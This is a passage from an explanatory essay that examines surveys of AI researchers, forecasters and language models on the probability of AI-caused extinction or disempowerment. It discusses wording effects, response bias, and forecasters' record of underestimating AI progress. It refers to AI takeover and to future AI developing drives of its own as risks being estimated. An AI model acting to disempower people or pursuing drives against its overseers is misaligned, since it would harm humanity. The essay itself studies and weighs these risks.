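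Extinction within a five-year period would also kill more than 10% of people, so no expert can consistently think it more likely than the catastrophe in the 2026 question. The median probability of sudden extinction by 2100 under rapid progress should therefore be at most 10%, and probably a good deal less, though the survey doesn't show how much less. Deriving a probability of extinction from Carlsmith's estimate requires a further assumption. If a quarter of AI takeovers would kill everyone, as Greenblatt guesses, a 10% chance of permanent disempowerment by AI would include a 2.5% chance of extinction.

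Grace acknowledges that the researchers' question has the same problem. It combines extinction with disempowerment, so nobody knows how much of the 5% applies to each. She thinks the share for literal extinction may be low, because some respondents wrote in other risks and AI researchers often seem to worry more about those. No question in the table covers marginalisation separately, so these surveys don't show how likely people think it is compared with a takeover.

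### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving other researchers a slightly different question. When the question named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 19.4%. The two sets of estimates are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

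The gap was much larger for questions about timing. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, Karger and colleagues (2023) gave college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to estimate existential risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those from an ordinary question. At that ratio, an answer of 5% would become about one in 20 million.

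Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% mean a tiny fraction of a percent, since they could easily have written 0% or 1%. Many also gave 10% or more, which would be an odd way to express a minuscule risk. She adds that the effect has been seen only once, as far as she knows, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. These replies make it unlikely that the true median is one in a million, but 5% is still an imprecise estimate.

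When the Council on Foreign Relations (2026) surveyed 350 experts about their general concerns, the top ones included disruption to jobs, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. A person can give extinction a 5% chance and still name jobs first, because losing jobs is far more likely. But the survey does suggest that asking people about extinction can make it look more central to their thinking than it is.

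### Who answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. If enough sceptics declined, the results would be too pessimistic.

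Only 15% of the researchers took part, so activists may have been more likely to respond, but Grace has fairly good evidence against a large effect. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention extinction. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people left when they saw the questions about extinction. Most importantly, activists can't explain why respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

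Selection bias matters much more in smaller groups. Few people would attend a summit on existential risk if they thought the risk was negligible, so the attendees' median estimate of 25% is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives an extreme example. In March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin then raised objections in a discussion. Before the talk, 89 audience members answered the question researchers had been asked in 2023, and were also told to assume that companies face little outside interference. Their median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. Afterwards it was in the 60–80% range.

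The added assumption and the choice of audience probably both raised the answers. The event also showed that some people change their estimates easily. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate after about an hour and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

Some researchers think AI experts give low estimates because they don't know the arguments. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term. A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. They also tended to see AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while the most concerned saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own.

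Ignorance may explain some of the disagreement, but people's views may also affect how much they learn. Those who worry about AI have more reason to read about the risks and learn the vocabulary than those who find the basic argument unconvincing. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. The Harvard results also complicate the ignorance explanation, because estimates given before the talk did not differ significantly between people who knew more about the subject and people who knew less. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents, many of whom knew little of the theory, agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

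### The answers of language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk gave 241 language models from 33 developers the question put to researchers in 2023, asking each model five times at each available reasoning setting. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human researchers.

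The agreement is weak evidence that the answers are correct, because it may come from the models' similar training. Developers train these models on much of the same text, which may include the survey and articles about it, and then train them further to give measured answers. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk likewise concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

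More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. This is harder to explain as simple repetition. The higher figures might reflect some information about the models' own abilities, but the more expensive models might also have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk or been trained differently afterwards. Newer models are also generally more capable than older ones but did not give higher figures, which makes the first explanation less convincing.

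### Forecasters' record on AI progress

We can't yet check anyone's forecast of extinction, but we can check the same groups' predictions about AI progress. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey expected that it would be 27 years before AI had an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, three years after the survey, Hindustan Times reported that Alpöge had proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude. A mathematician was involved, but the error is too large to be explained by how we define AI solving a problem.

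The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also underestimated the pace of AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report on forecasts from late 2025, found that benchmark results had outpaced most panellists' near-term expectations. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

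In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did so to a lesser degree, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed that by July. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

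People have badly underestimated AI since about 2023, but they do not always underestimate it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that a group of people who follow AI closely mostly came close in their predictions for that year's benchmarks. Grace and colleagues report that between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers moved their predictions later for most of the tasks they had been asked about.

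This is a good reason to give less weight to low estimates of risk that depend on slow progress. On the 2026 panel's figures, an expert who switched from expecting slow progress to rapid progress would estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 to be five times as high. The superforecasters' 0.38% is especially suspect because it dates from 2022, and superforecasters have since been among the worst at predicting AI progress.

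A forecaster who was wrong about AI progress in mathematics can still be right about extinction. A superforecaster may have given a low probability of extinction because killing every human being is extremely difficult, and AI results on the FrontierMath benchmark don't show that it is easy. Revenue and test scores also don't show whether developers will succeed in giving AI systems the goals they intend. Forecasters who underestimated progress in AI capability may also have underestimated progress in safety, but nobody has scored their forecasts on that.
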